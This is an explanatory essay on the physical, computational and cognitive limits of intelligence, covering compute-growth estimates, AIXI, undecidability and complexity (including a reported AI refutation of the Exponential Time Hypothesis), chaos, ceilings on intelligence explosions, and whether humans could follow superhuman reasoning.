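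For chips, the quantity that matters is the number of operations per joule of energy. The research group Epoch AI estimates that present technology has room for a 200-fold improvement, or about 2 orders of magnitude. A more distant limit comes from the physicist Rolf Landauer, who argued in 1961 that erasing one bit of information must use at least a certain amount of energy, equal to kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so one joule pays for at most about 3 × 10²⁰ erasures. An operation on two 8-bit numbers takes in 16 bits and gives out 8, so it discards 8. Forethought rounds this up to 10 to allow for steps along the way:

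- 3 × 10²⁰ erasures per joule ÷ 10 erasures per operation = 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule
- 3 × 10¹⁹ ÷ 10¹³ operations per joule today = 3 × 10⁶, or about 6.5 orders of magnitude

The assumption of 10 erasures per operation is optimistic. An ordinary circuit for multiplying 8-bit numbers has hundreds of logic gates, and most of them discard information. Engineers could get close to 10 only by making nearly all of those steps reversible, so that they erase nothing. With 300 erasures per operation, the room for improvement would shrink from 6.5 to 5 orders of magnitude. But Landauer's limit doesn't apply to operations that erase nothing, so fully reversible computers could in principle improve by more than 6.5 orders of magnitude.

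The third step is to make and power more chips. Forethought estimates that AI chips used 0.1% to 0.3% of the world's electricity in 2025, and that this share could grow a hundredfold. Solar power on Earth could raise the total energy supply about 3,000 times. Together, these would multiply the power available to AI chips by 300,000, or about 5 orders of magnitude. Capturing all the Sun's energy would multiply it by roughly another billion.

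| Source of growth | Orders of magnitude, using energy on Earth | Orders of magnitude, using all the Sun's energy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Better software | 12 | 12 |
| Better chips | 6 | 6 |
| More chips | 5 | 14 |
| Total | 23 | 32 |

The brain's energy efficiency can be measured on the same scale as a chip's. If the brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations a second on 20 watts, it does 5 × 10¹³ operations per joule.

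| | Operations per joule | Orders of magnitude below the Landauer figure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Brain, if it matches 10¹³ operations a second | 5 × 10¹¹ | 7.8 |
| AI chips in 2025 | 10¹³ | 6.5 |
| Brain, if it matches 10¹⁵ | 5 × 10¹³ | 5.8 |
| Brain, if it matches 10¹⁷ | 5 × 10¹⁵ | 3.8 |
| Landauer figure, with 10 erasures per operation | 3 × 10¹⁹ | 0 |

On Carlsmith's central estimate, the brain is about five times as energy-efficient as the chips of 2025 and about 600,000 times less efficient than the physical limit. That limit, 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule, also gives a rough upper bound on how much the brain could compute. With 20 watts, it could do at most 6 × 10²⁰ operations a second. This use of the brain's energy budget is one of Carlsmith's four methods, and it is part of why he doubts that matching the brain takes more than 10²¹ operations a second.

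Landauer's limit concerns energy, but physics also limits speed. In 2000 the physicist Seth Lloyd calculated that one kilogram of matter, constrained only by the basic laws of physics, could perform at most about 5 × 10⁵⁰ elementary operations a second, some 35 orders of magnitude more than the brain. To reach that speed, the computer would have to turn all its mass into energy, and it would be hotter than the centre of the Sun. Lloyd's limit gives little idea of what is achievable, because it rules out almost nothing that anyone might build.

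### How firm the estimate is

Forethought calls its note rough and says it is less confident than usual in the methods and conclusions. The three steps also differ greatly in how well they are supported. Physicists know how much energy the Sun gives off, and Landauer's limit follows from well-tested physics, though it is uncertain whether engineers could approach it. The software step, which supplies more than half of the 23 orders of magnitude, has no comparable foundation.

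The estimate's starting point depends on how much computing the brain does. Carlsmith's figure of 10¹⁵ FLOPs per second adds up to 10²⁴ FLOPs over about thirty years of learning. At 10¹³ per second, the gap between people and GPT-6 would be 7 orders of magnitude instead of 5, and at 10¹⁷ it would be 3. The comparison also leaves out evolution's contribution. A baby starts with a brain shaped by hundreds of millions of years of selection, and a program without that inheritance has to get its equivalent from training or from its designers. Some of machine learning's apparent inefficiency may come from having to do this. The further 4 to 10 orders of magnitude are a judgement about how much better than a brain a learner could be, and nobody has built a learner that would test it.

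The total depends heavily on the estimate chosen for each step. A cautious version allows 3 orders of magnitude for software to catch up with people and 4 for it to go beyond them, 2 for chips on present technology and 5 for chip production on Earth, which makes 14. A generous one allows 7 and 10 for software, 6 for chips and 14 for using the whole output of the Sun, which makes 37. Genewein and colleagues claim much less. They think a few more orders of magnitude should be possible in the next few years, and ten in a decade only if recent trends hold. Each year, hardware improves 1.5-fold, spending grows 2.5-fold and algorithms become 3 times as efficient, which together multiply effective compute about tenfold. If algorithms kept improving 3-fold a year, 12 orders of magnitude of software progress would take 25 years.

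Still, even the cautious total of 14 orders of magnitude is a factor of a hundred trillion. Anyone who claims that machines are already close to the physical limits on computing would have to show that nearly every step of the estimate is wrong in the same direction. Progress might stop well short of those limits for other reasons, such as research getting harder faster than machines get better at it.

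### Computing power is not intelligence

Nobody knows how to convert effective compute into intelligence, and a factor of 10²³ in compute is not the same factor in intelligence. Zheng and Meister are therefore wrong to infer, simply from computing power doubling every two years, that machines will clearly excel at any task people now do.

A chess program that only checks every possible line of play shows how large the difference can be. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so looking one turn further ahead takes about 30 times as much work. With 10²³ times as much computing power, the program would see only about 15 turns further, or seven or eight moves by each player. Counting better software as effective compute doesn't solve the problem of turning computing power into ability, because effective compute treats better software as an equivalent amount of extra hardware running the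 old software. Genewein and colleagues similarly argue that adding computing power to a brute-force search fails in almost every realistic problem, including chess, and that the big gains have come from methods that avoid looking at most of the possibilities. Simple approximations of AIXI, the top scorer on Legg and Hutter's measure, need very rapidly growing amounts of computing power for each equal step in intelligence.

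For other purposes, more computing helps directly. Genewein and colleagues calculate that with ten orders of magnitude more computing, developers could run more copies of each AI program running today than there are people. No copy would be more intelligent than the original, but together they could form what Bostrom described as a collective superintelligence.

There is little evidence about what happens between these cases. Genewein and colleagues describe two possibilities for AI in general if effective compute grows exponentially. Ability would grow only at a steady rate if each equal gain took ten times as much effective compute as the last, but it would grow exponentially if it were proportional to effective compute. Researchers have used simple formulas to predict the performance of larger models quite accurately over limited ranges, though some of those formulas have failed.

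Training GPT-4, which passed professional exams, took about four orders of magnitude more computation than training GPT-2, which wrote passable paragraphs. Better algorithms added the equivalent of nearly two more orders of magnitude, if algorithms improved threefold a year. Twenty-three orders of magnitude would allow about four more steps as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4. No one knows whether the fourth would add as much ability as the first, and the answer depends partly on the unit used to measure ability, as in Ord's chess example.

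## What could no intelligence do, however powerful?

Physics allows machines to far exceed the human brain, but there are some tasks that no reasoner could do, and others that none could finish in time. AIXI is as intelligent as an agent can be on Legg and Hutter's measure. Nobody could build it, but its mathematics shows what perfect reasoning would achieve and where it would still fail.

### The best possible reasoner

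AIXI starts with only the assumption that a computer could simulate its environment. It treats every program that could be running the environment as a hypothesis about how the world works and what earns reward. As in Legg and Hutter's formula, each extra bit of program length halves a hypothesis's weight. AIXI then updates the weights by Bayes' rule, multiplying each one by the probability its hypothesis gave to what happened.

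Suppose AIXI is betting on a coin and only two hypotheses matter: a 10-bit program for a fair coin and a 20-bit program for a coin that lands heads 90% of the time. The fair coin starts out 1,024 times as likely. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the biased coin by 0.9 ÷ 0.5 = 1.8, so it takes 12 heads in a row for the biased coin to become more likely.

AIXI chooses an action by calculating the expected reward of each possible plan, averaged over all the hypotheses by weight, and following the best plan. Genewein and colleagues point out that this also determines how much AIXI explores. Trying something new is worthwhile if what AIXI learns is likely to bring more reward later, and it stops exploring once it is sure enough. Someone still has to specify how to weigh reward now against reward later, since no weighting is uniquely correct.

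If ξ stands for the weighted mixture of all the hypotheses, the reward that an agent π can expect is:

V(π, ξ) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ) = Υ(π)

AIXI is by definition the agent with the highest value on the left. The sum in the middle is Legg and Hutter's score, so no agent can score higher than AIXI.

This makes AIXI the best on average, but not in every environment. If it has to choose between two doors, and the wrong one locks behind it for ever, it may choose wrongly. An agent whose builder happened to program it to take the right door will then beat it. A specialised program could also beat AIXI on a particular benchmark, though Genewein and colleagues note that AIXI would eventually win as the tests became broader. AIXI's method of prediction, which the mathematician Ray Solomonoff devised in the 1960s, makes the fewest mistakes on average over all computable environments. It therefore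 sets a limit on how much any agent can learn from a given amount of data.

These results assume that a computer could simulate the real world. Most scientists accept this, although the physicist Roger Penrose has suggested that consciousness may depend on physics that no computer could reproduce. AIXI also has no hypothesis for a world that contains itself or another AIXI, because its hypotheses cover only worlds a computer could simulate, and no computer could run AIXI. Genewein and colleagues report a recent extension of the theory that deals with this problem.

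### Questions that no method can settle

AIXI can't be a real program because it would have to compute what every other program outputs. Some programs run forever without producing any more output, and no method can identify all of them.

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can always tell whether a given program will eventually stop. Suppose such a program, H, existed. A programmer could then write a second program, D, that runs H on D's own code and does the opposite of what H predicts. If H predicts that D will stop, D runs for ever, and if H predicts that D will run for ever, D stops. H is wrong either way, so it can't exist. The proof doesn't depend on how H works, so making H more intelligent doesn't help. Kurt Gödel had found a similar limit in mathematics five years earlier. Any consistent set of axioms that covers basic arithmetic, and that a computer could list, leaves some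 true statements about numbers unprovable.

Both results rule out a method that works in every case, but individual cases can still be easy. Programmers often prove that a particular program will stop, and a more intelligent agent could settle many cases that people can't. It could not reliably check arbitrary programs for bad behaviour, but it could insist on programs written in a way that makes them easy to check. It is hard to think of anything people want that requires an answer in every case.

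### Problems that take too long

Other problems have a method that always works but takes too long. If the number of steps doubles with each item added to a problem, 100 items take about 10³⁰ steps, and a computer that does 10¹⁸ steps a second needs 40,000 years. A computer a million times faster could handle only 20 more items in the same time.

P is the set of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve quickly, meaning in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the set of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed proof that the answer is yes. Most experts believe that some problems in NP are not in P, but nobody has proved it.

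Even if they are right, this often has little bearing on what a machine can do in practice. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* gives the example of finding the shortest round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden. Keld Helsgaun found a route of 855,597 units in March 2003. By June, researchers had shown that no route could be shorter than 855,528, so his was within a hundredth of one percent of the best, which would have been good enough for a delivery company. Proving that his route was the best took until May 2004, and the whole computation used the equivalent of 85 years on a single computer.

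Hardness results usually concern worst cases and exact answers, while most real tasks involve ordinary cases and need only good answers. For example, chess has more than 10⁴⁴ legal positions, and a computer that examined 10¹⁸ of them a second would need over 3 billion billion years to finish. Yet a free program on a phone can beat the world champion while examining a tiny fraction of them, because it only has to make fewer mistakes than its opponent. Even perfect chess may be possible for some machine. A computer that used the Sun's whole output at Landauer's limit could do about 10⁴⁷ operations a second if each one erased a single bit, though it would also need somewhere to store the results.

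Hardness matters more when an opponent picks the problem. A modern encryption key can take about 10⁷⁷ values, and the same Sun-powered computer would need around 3 × 10²² years to try them all, even at one operation per key. A more intelligent attacker would instead look for a bug in the software, trick someone into giving up the key, or search for a mathematical shortcut, which nobody has proved impossible.

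Mathematicians have proved little about how hard problems are in general. One measure of a problem's difficulty is the number of logic gates a circuit needs to solve it. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem*, the best lower bounds on this number for general circuits on comparable problems had grown only in proportion to the size of the input. In late 2026, two researchers noticed a slightly stronger bound, for checking whether a list contains duplicates, in a long proof by an OpenAI model. Independent specialists have not yet confirmed it.

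### A limit that may already have fallen

The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) was one of the most widely used assumptions about how hard computational problems are until AI systems produced what Genewein and colleagues call "candidate refutations" in October 2026. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether each variable can be set to true or false so that every condition on a list is satisfied. Each condition has three parts, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". With n variables, there are 2ⁿ combinations to try.

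Methods faster than trying every choice have existed for decades. But in 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed that there is a limit to the improvement. For some number c above zero, every method would need at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, where n is the number of variables. If c were 0.1, for example, this minimum would double with every ten extra variables.

OpenAI published a proof that this is false, and Anthropic followed with its own paper. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow describes the result in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Leaving out a minor factor, OpenAI's algorithm takes about this many steps, where C is a constant:

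2^(C × n × log log n ÷ √(log n))

The fraction log log n ÷ √(log n) shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the number of steps eventually falls below 2^(cn) for any fixed c. But the fraction shrinks extremely slowly. If the logarithms are base 2, it is 0.97 for a million variables and still about 0.3 when the number of variables has 300 digits. The algorithm is therefore no use for solving real problems faster. OpenAI cautioned that practical improvements would need much more research, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Models Produce Breakthrough Mathematical Proofs and Results*.

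The strongest evidence for the proof is a version in Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal argument. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* explains that the Lean version proves a slightly weaker bound than the paper, but still refutes ETH. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali have posted simpler proofs. Fortnow had not checked the proof himself, but thought it safe to assume that ETH was false.

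Impagliazzo and Paturi are reviewing the proof with Ryan Williams of MIT. A 7 November report was titled *Exponential Time Hypothesis Disproof by AI Awaits Expert Verdict* (2026), and in early December Eurasia Review still described the results as claims. A logical mistake seems unlikely after the Lean check, but people still have to confirm that the formal statement correctly expresses ETH.

A refutation would leave P versus NP open. Computational Complexity notes that it gives nothing new for finding the shortest round trip, because translating that problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables. It wouldn't directly break existing encryption either, according to NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory*. Still, if the proof holds, hundreds of papers relied on a limit that doesn't exist. Turing's result is a theorem, so it can't be refuted, but most of the limits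 in this part of computer science are conjectures, and a more capable reasoner might overturn some of them.

### Chaos

In a chaotic system, such as the weather, small errors grow exponentially. Suppose an error doubles every two days, so that an initial error e grows to e × 2^(t/2) after t days. A forecast that is useful until the error reaches E then lasts 2 × log₂(E ÷ e) days. Measuring ten times as precisely divides e by 10, which adds 2 × log₂(10), or about 6.6 days, to the forecast.

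| Improvement in precision | Extra days of forecast |
| --- | --- |
| 10 times | 6.6 |
| 1,000 times | 20 |
| 1 million times | 40 |
| 1 trillion times | 80 |

Each tenfold improvement in the precision of measurements adds the same few days to a weather forecast. Extending a ten-day forecast to a year would require measurements about 10⁵³ times as precise. For comparison, the observable universe is only about 10³⁷ times as wide as an atom. A more intelligent forecaster could build a better model of the atmosphere, but even a perfect model can't remove the errors in the measurements fed into it. The real atmosphere may be even less predictable. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that errors grow faster in small eddies than in large weather systems, so each gain in precision would add less time than the one before.

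Quantum mechanics also prevents anyone from reducing the initial error to zero. Suppose each bounce in a pinball machine makes the error in the ball's position five times larger. If the ball weighs 80 grams and bounces ten times a second, the smallest initial error that quantum mechanics allows is around 10⁻¹⁷ metres, far smaller than an atom. The error would still reach a centimetre after about 22 bounces, or just over two seconds.

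Chaos limits prediction more than it limits control. A superintelligence that couldn't predict whether it will rain on a given day next year could still put a roof over whatever has to stay dry. It could also correct errors before they grow, as the computers in some fighter jets do many times a second to keep an unstable aircraft flying. And averages can be predictable even when the details aren't, so it would still know that summer will be warmer than winter.

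### Missing observations and slow experiments

An agent cannot work out by reasoning alone which of two hypotheses is true if both fit everything it has seen equally well. It can prefer the simpler one, as AIXI does, but it needs new observations to find out whether that one is right.

Suppose exactly one of a million equally likely chemical mixtures works, and any number of them can go into a single test. Someone who tests them one at a time needs about 500,000 tests on average. A perfect planner tests half of the remaining mixtures together each time and needs about 20 tests. It can't do better, because identifying the right mixture takes about 20 bits of information and each yes-or-no result gives at most one. Intelligence can therefore enormously reduce the amount of evidence needed, but not to zero.

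Other agents can be unpredictable on purpose. Someone who plays rock, paper, scissors by rolling a die will break even on average against any opponent, including a superintelligence. Ord adds that a perfect reasoner could still lose a game whose rules favour the other side.

Experiments also take time. Genewein and colleagues point out that faster thinking doesn't speed up the physical world, and that some systems, including living things and economies, may be too complicated to simulate precisely enough to replace experiments. A medical project that takes ten years, four for thinking and six for waiting to see how patients do, would still take six years with infinitely fast thinking. A better researcher might shorten the wait by finding an early sign in the blood that predicts the outcome, or by running several trials at once. But if each trial depends on the result of the last, they can't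 all run together.

Genewein and colleagues argue that limits like these rule out an all-knowing or all-powerful superintelligence, but that we can't tell from them whether a superintelligence could cure ageing or simulate a whole human brain.

### Where an intelligence explosion might stop

These limits apply to any reasoner. An AI that improves itself could also stop improving much earlier. Ord points out that people who discuss intelligence explosions sometimes tacitly assume that one would end only at the limits of intelligence itself, and then treat the result as all-knowing or perfectly rational. He lists six kinds of ceiling, starting with the highest:

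- Intelligence itself: even a perfect reasoner needs experiments and can't predict everything.
- Resources: the solar system has one of the galaxy's roughly 200 billion stars, and reaching the others would be slow. If an intelligence that used the whole galaxy would be smarter than one that used a single star, it is a long way off.
- The type of hardware: the best possible silicon chip may be far below what physics allows.
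- The type of algorithm: the best possible neural network may make much poorer use of its computing power than some other design would.
- Training data: some knowledge is hard to put into words or depends on context, so a very intelligent system might never learn certain skills.
- The starting system: the first AI to improve itself may have flaws that stop progress before it reaches any of the other ceilings.

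A lack of data could hold AI back even with unlimited computing power. Much recent progress has come from training AI on tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as mathematics and programming. Ord thinks progress may level off on tasks that a computer can't check.

How fast an intelligence explosion could go depends on how long each round of improvement takes, which Ord calls the generation time. Many models assume that an AI's capability A grows at a rate of k × A^r, where k and r are constants. Growth is exponential if r is 1, but if r is greater than 1, A reaches infinity on a definite date. Ord shows that this result depends on treating improvement as continuous. In reality each round takes time and adds a finite amount, so A can become infinite by a given date only if the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough for infinitely many rounds to fit in before then.

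In 1985, Solomonoff described a case in which computer speed would become infinite in a finite time. Suppose AIs that do research double the speed of computers in two years. The AIs then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. These periods add up to four years.

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Suppose that in Solomonoff's example no round can take less than a month. The first five doublings then take just under four years, and after that computers double in speed every month. That is about 4,000-fold growth a year, which is extraordinarily fast but still ordinary exponential growth. Ord expects an explosion to go through similar phases, which he numbers from 0 to 3:

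| Phase | What happens | Growth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | People do the research | Slow exponential |
| 1 | AI takes over more of the work, and each round gets shorter | Faster than exponential |
| 2 | Rounds can't get any shorter | Fast exponential |
| 3 | Capability approaches a ceiling | Slows until it levels off |

Phase 3 could come early. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) models when self-improvement feeds on itself and when it stops doing so. It divides the boost that better AI gives to further research by the rate at which that research gets harder. While the result is above 1, each gain leads to a larger one, and below 1 the gains die away.

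In Burtsev's main example, capability x runs from 0 today to 1 at the limit of the current research approach, and the difficulty term is 2 ÷ (1 − x). If the boost stays at 5, the ratio of boost to difficulty starts at 2.5 and falls to 1 when x reaches 0.6. Self-amplification therefore ends with 40% of the distance to the limit remaining, although slower progress can continue. The numbers are illustrative, and Burtsev notes that a scientific breakthrough could move the limit further away.

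That last point is the main reason to doubt that a low ceiling would last. An AI that had reached the limits of neural networks might be able to invent their replacement, but Ord worries that, depending on the system it started from, it might not be capable enough. If he is right, two intelligence explosions that began with different systems could end at very different levels. He doesn't estimate how likely an early stop is, and nobody has data that would settle the question.

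A low ceiling on intelligence wouldn't make the change gradual. Ord points out that if AI only made research ten times faster, without an intelligence explosion, a decade's worth of AI progress would still happen every year.

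## Are there thoughts that humans could never follow?

Turing's theorem and the speed of light limit people and machines alike. Human minds may also have limits that a greater intelligence would not share. Anyone with enough time and paper could eventually follow the reasoning of a superintelligence that differed from people only in speed and memory. But if its thinking also differed in kind, people would never understand some of its ideas, however long they studied them.

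### Deutsch's argument that nothing is closed to us

The physicist David Deutsch, who founded the field of quantum computing, thinks there is no difference in kind. The argument that Deutsch (2019), in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, gives in a few lines has four steps:

1. All thinking is a form of computation.
2. Any computer that has a universal set of basic operations can imitate any other computer, given enough time and memory.
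3. The human brain has such a set.
4. So people can think anything that an artificial mind can. They differ only in speed and memory, and technology can equalize both.

Turing established the second step in the 1930s. A patient person with a pencil can carry out the basic operations, which supports the third. Deutsch bases the first on physics. In an essay for the Oxford Martin School, he argues that a computer program could in principle imitate anything a physical object does, as closely as anyone likes. Brains are physical objects, so this applies to them too.

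In *The Beginning of Infinity*, David Deutsch concludes more broadly that people can explain anything that has an explanation. The astronomer Martin Rees had speculated that parts of reality might be beyond human brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. According to passages in the online discussion *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, Deutsch replies that computers can make up for any shortage of speed or memory, as pencil and paper have for centuries. If Rees means a limit that no such aid could overcome, Deutsch thinks Rees is in effect appealing to the supernatural.

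In the book, Deutsch relies on both Turing's theorem about universality and the conjecture that people are "universal explainers". He guesses that any true AI would be one too. He allows that this second kind of universality could have several levels, but tentatively assumes it has only one, because humans seem to have acquired all the relevant abilities in a single jump.

Deutsch also gives a good reason not to infer a limit on human thought from what people have failed to think of so far. For hundreds of thousands of years, humans had the same mental potential as people today but invented almost nothing. He blames cultures that suppressed new ideas. Whatever the cause, anyone who judged those people by their ideas would have badly underestimated them.

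### A billion years with a pencil

Suppose a machine with the computing power of a human brain understands a theory that no person has ever grasped, and uses it to answer a question in about half a minute. On Carlsmith's central estimate of 10¹⁵ operations a second, a clerk who repeated the work by hand, at one operation a second and without sleep, would need a billion years:

- 10¹⁵ operations a second × 32 seconds = 3.2 × 10¹⁶ operations
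- 3.2 × 10¹⁶ seconds ÷ 3.2 × 10⁷ seconds in a year = 10⁹ years

At fifty operations to a page, her notes would make a pile of paper more than 60 million kilometres high.

She would get the right answer without ever needing to know what the theory was about. At each step, she would look up a rule and write down a few digits. If a new clerk took over every morning, the answer would be the same, though no clerk would have seen more than 86,400 of the steps. Running a computation is therefore not enough to understand it.

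In 1980 the philosopher John Searle used a similar case, the Chinese Room, to argue that no program can understand anything. *Thought Experiments for Conceptual Work* (2026) takes it as its worked example. The clerk's case assumes only that *she* doesn't understand, which is a much weaker premise. The clerk, the rules and the paper may understand together, but that understanding would belong to the running program, and would remain if a motor replaced her.

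A mind far simpler than a human's could carry out the steps of a thought without understanding it. One universal Turing machine, which the mathematician Yurii Rogozhin published in 1996, has only 22 rules. An animal that learned to follow those rules without error could, with enough tape and time, simulate a physicist, but nobody would say that the animal understood quantum theory.

A participant in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* says that as a small child he could have learned to manipulate the symbols of Boolean logic, but would have had no idea why he was doing it or how it related to anything else. If he had forgotten a rule, he couldn't have worked it out again, and he might not have noticed it was gone. People who understand something can usually reconstruct it, spot mistakes in it and use it elsewhere.

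Deutsch can reply that people aren't limited to following rules. The clerk could notice that the same block of a million steps keeps coming back, guess what it is for and give it a name. Mathematicians get through long proofs in much this way. But his conclusion then depends on a further premise that Turing's theorem doesn't cover, namely that every explanation divides into pieces small enough for a human mind and that a person can put the pieces back together.

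Some ideas are hard to divide into parts that can be considered separately. In *How Many Variables Can Humans Process?* (2005), the psychologist Graeme Halford and colleagues asked people to interpret graphs in which the effect of each factor depended on all the others, so they had to consider every factor at once. Accuracy fell when the number of factors rose from three to four, and with five factors people did no better than guessing. Statisticians do work with five factors, but they use algebra to keep track of them.

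The four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ, shows how far this kind of help goes. The standard proof, from 1997, reduces the problem to 633 arrangements of regions, which a computer checks. Mathematicians can understand why checking these arrangements is enough, but nobody keeps all 633 in mind and sees why each one works, so they have to rely on the computer for the details.

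An explanation could also be too long for a human to learn. Even at a memory champion's rate of learning, a lifetime would be too short for a theory that takes four gigabytes to state. The basic laws of physics fit on a page, but a complete account of how a living cell works may not.

Deutsch would say that better technology can remove such limits. If the technology is an external computer, people get the answers but are in the clerk's position. If it enlarges the brain, the enlarged mind might understand, as the same participant in the discussion accepts. But that mind still couldn't explain everything it knew to someone whose brain was unchanged, just as an adult can't explain semiconductor physics to a five-year-old. The claim that humans can understand anything would then be true only of humans who had become more like the machines.

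### Chimpanzees and cognitive closure

The standard account of subjects that a mind can never understand comes from the philosopher Colin McGinn's *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989). A mind is cognitively closed to a property if its ways of forming concepts can never lead it to grasp that property. Closure depends on the kind of mind, so a monkey may be able to grasp properties that a rat can't, and humans may grasp some that are closed to monkeys.

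McGinn thought that humans can't understand the property of the brain that produces consciousness. People know consciousness by introspection, which doesn't reveal the brain, and they know the brain through the senses, which don't reveal consciousness. He argued that no concept they could build from either source would connect the two. But he held that the connection is natural and that a different mind might find it simple. This answers Deutsch's charge about the supernatural, since something natural can be beyond some minds, as quantum theory is beyond chimpanzees.

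The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected to the comparison with animals. He argued that a monkey isn't puzzled by electrons, because it can't understand the question, whereas people understand the question about consciousness well enough to write books about it. That difference is real, but it applies only to questions people can ask, and we have no way to list any that never occur to us.

Bostrom bases his case for quality superintelligence on a comparison between humans and chimpanzees. Human brains are only about three times as large as those of chimpanzees and consist of similar cells, but a chimpanzee that thought a thousand times faster would still not develop physics. Bostrom suggests that without the brain systems that support complex language, humans might have been just another species of ape. If a few additional abilities made that much difference, a mind with several abilities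 that humans lack could be as far beyond us as we are beyond chimpanzees.

The cause of the difference between apes and humans is less clear than this suggests. In 2007 the psychologist Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees and 105 two-year-old children. The two groups did about equally well on tasks involving space, quantity and cause, but the children were far better at learning from others. This fits Deutsch's view that the decisive step was the ability to copy complex behaviour by working out its purpose, which allowed knowledge to build up over generations. On that view, the step from apes to humans happened once, and there may be no similar step above it.

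Scientific American's *Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?* argues that we should expect a limit because natural selection shaped human brains for reproduction, not for understanding black holes. But selection didn't shape them for quantum theory either, and people discovered it anyway. The chimpanzee comparison shows that minds can differ in ways that more time wouldn't overcome. Whether any mind could surpass ours in that way is still open, and neither side has a test that would settle it.

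### What players have learned from machines

Chess and Go offer some evidence about the smaller question of how much of a superhuman skill people can absorb. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself and became much stronger than any human. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomasev and colleagues (2025) extracted ideas from AlphaZero that human players didn't seem to have and tried to teach them to four of the best players in the world.

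AlphaZero turns every position into a long list of numbers. The researchers treated a concept as a direction among those numbers, which they call a vector, v. To find one, they compared the positions along the line of play that AlphaZero preferred, z⁺, with those along a line it rejected, z⁻, and searched for a vector that scored the preferred positions at least as high:

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

Many vectors meet this condition without standing for anything useful, so the researchers applied two filters. A concept had to be teachable, meaning that another AI agent could learn it from examples, and new, meaning that it contained information that human games lacked.

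The four grandmasters were all current or former world champions. They first tried to solve puzzles that illustrated the concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. All four did better on the new puzzles. Top players could therefore learn ideas from a machine that human players had apparently missed for centuries, without anyone first putting those ideas into words.

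Schut and colleagues call the study preliminary and small. With four players, it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the concepts and how much from getting used to this kind of puzzle. The teachability filter also discarded any concept that the other AI agent couldn't learn. The grandmasters were tested only on the concepts that remained, so the study can't show what share of AlphaZero's knowledge people could absorb.

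It helps that machine and human knowledge of chess overlap. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human concepts can be recovered from the program's internal numbers, though it never saw a human game. The overlap may be smaller in the parts of a program that contribute most to its strength. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) examined a different network that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers represented ideas such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy fell to between 50% and 65% in the deeper layers, which contribute more. Those layers might contain concepts people could learn if they had names for them. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) argues that people will need new words for machine concepts. Chess players have adopted new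 words before, such as "zugzwang" for a position in which any move makes things worse.

In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), Minkyu Shin and colleagues analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. They used a superhuman program to generate 58 billion alternative patterns of play and estimate how much each move changed the player's chance of winning compared with the move the program would have chosen.

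Professional Go players made significantly better decisions after superhuman programs appeared. They also played more moves that nobody had played before, and these were better than the new moves of earlier years. AlphaGo and its successors may have freed players from traditional strategies.

A program judged the play, so players who imitated programs would automatically score well. This bias matters less because programs of this kind win, so agreeing with them usually indicates strong play. It is harder to tell how much of the gain comes from understanding and how much from memory, since a player can memorize a machine's opening moves without knowing why they work.

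In both games, people improved by studying a stronger player but did not catch up with it. Part of the remaining gap is ordinary calculation. A grandmaster can adopt AlphaZero's idea of which positions are good, but can't examine thousands of positions a second to check whether the idea works in the current game. Deutsch allows for such differences in speed and memory. Nobody has measured whether they account for the whole gap.

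### The abstraction barrier

Machines may instead be unable to get beyond human ideas. Genewein and colleagues call this the abstraction barrier and credit the hypothesis to their co-author Alexander Lerchner. Current models learn mainly from text, which already consists of human concepts. Lerchner argues that computation alone can't discover new basic concepts, because an agent with experiences must connect symbols to the physical world. If he is right, today's models are superhuman only because of their speed and memory.

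Genewein and colleagues imagine a modern model trained on as much text as today's models, but with scientific content that stops before Isaac Newton. They think it highly improbable that this model could reason its way to general relativity, let alone quantum mechanics, because it would lack calculus, universal gravitation and electromagnetism.

That is surely right, but a person with only those texts would fail too. Humanity took over two centuries to get from Newton's laws to general relativity, and had better instruments by the end. Mercury's orbit, for example, shifts by 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory predicts, and nobody could have learned this from books written before Newton was born. The thought experiment shows that some discoveries need new observations, and a superintelligence would need them too.

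In 2025, Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, proposed a fairer test: whether an AI with the information Einstein had in the early 1900s could come up with general relativity. He said that AI at the time clearly could not. *Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) reports a similar argument by the computer scientist Tom Zahavy that language models struggle with leaps such as the one from Newton's mechanics to Einstein's.

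The philosopher Margaret Boden's three levels of creativity help to locate the supposed barrier:

| Level | What it involves | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Combinational | Joining familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways | Poetic images |
| Exploratory | Finding something new within existing rules or concepts | AlphaGo's surprising move 37 against Lee Sedol in 2016 |
| Transformative | Creating a new set of concepts | Relativity, or Cubism |

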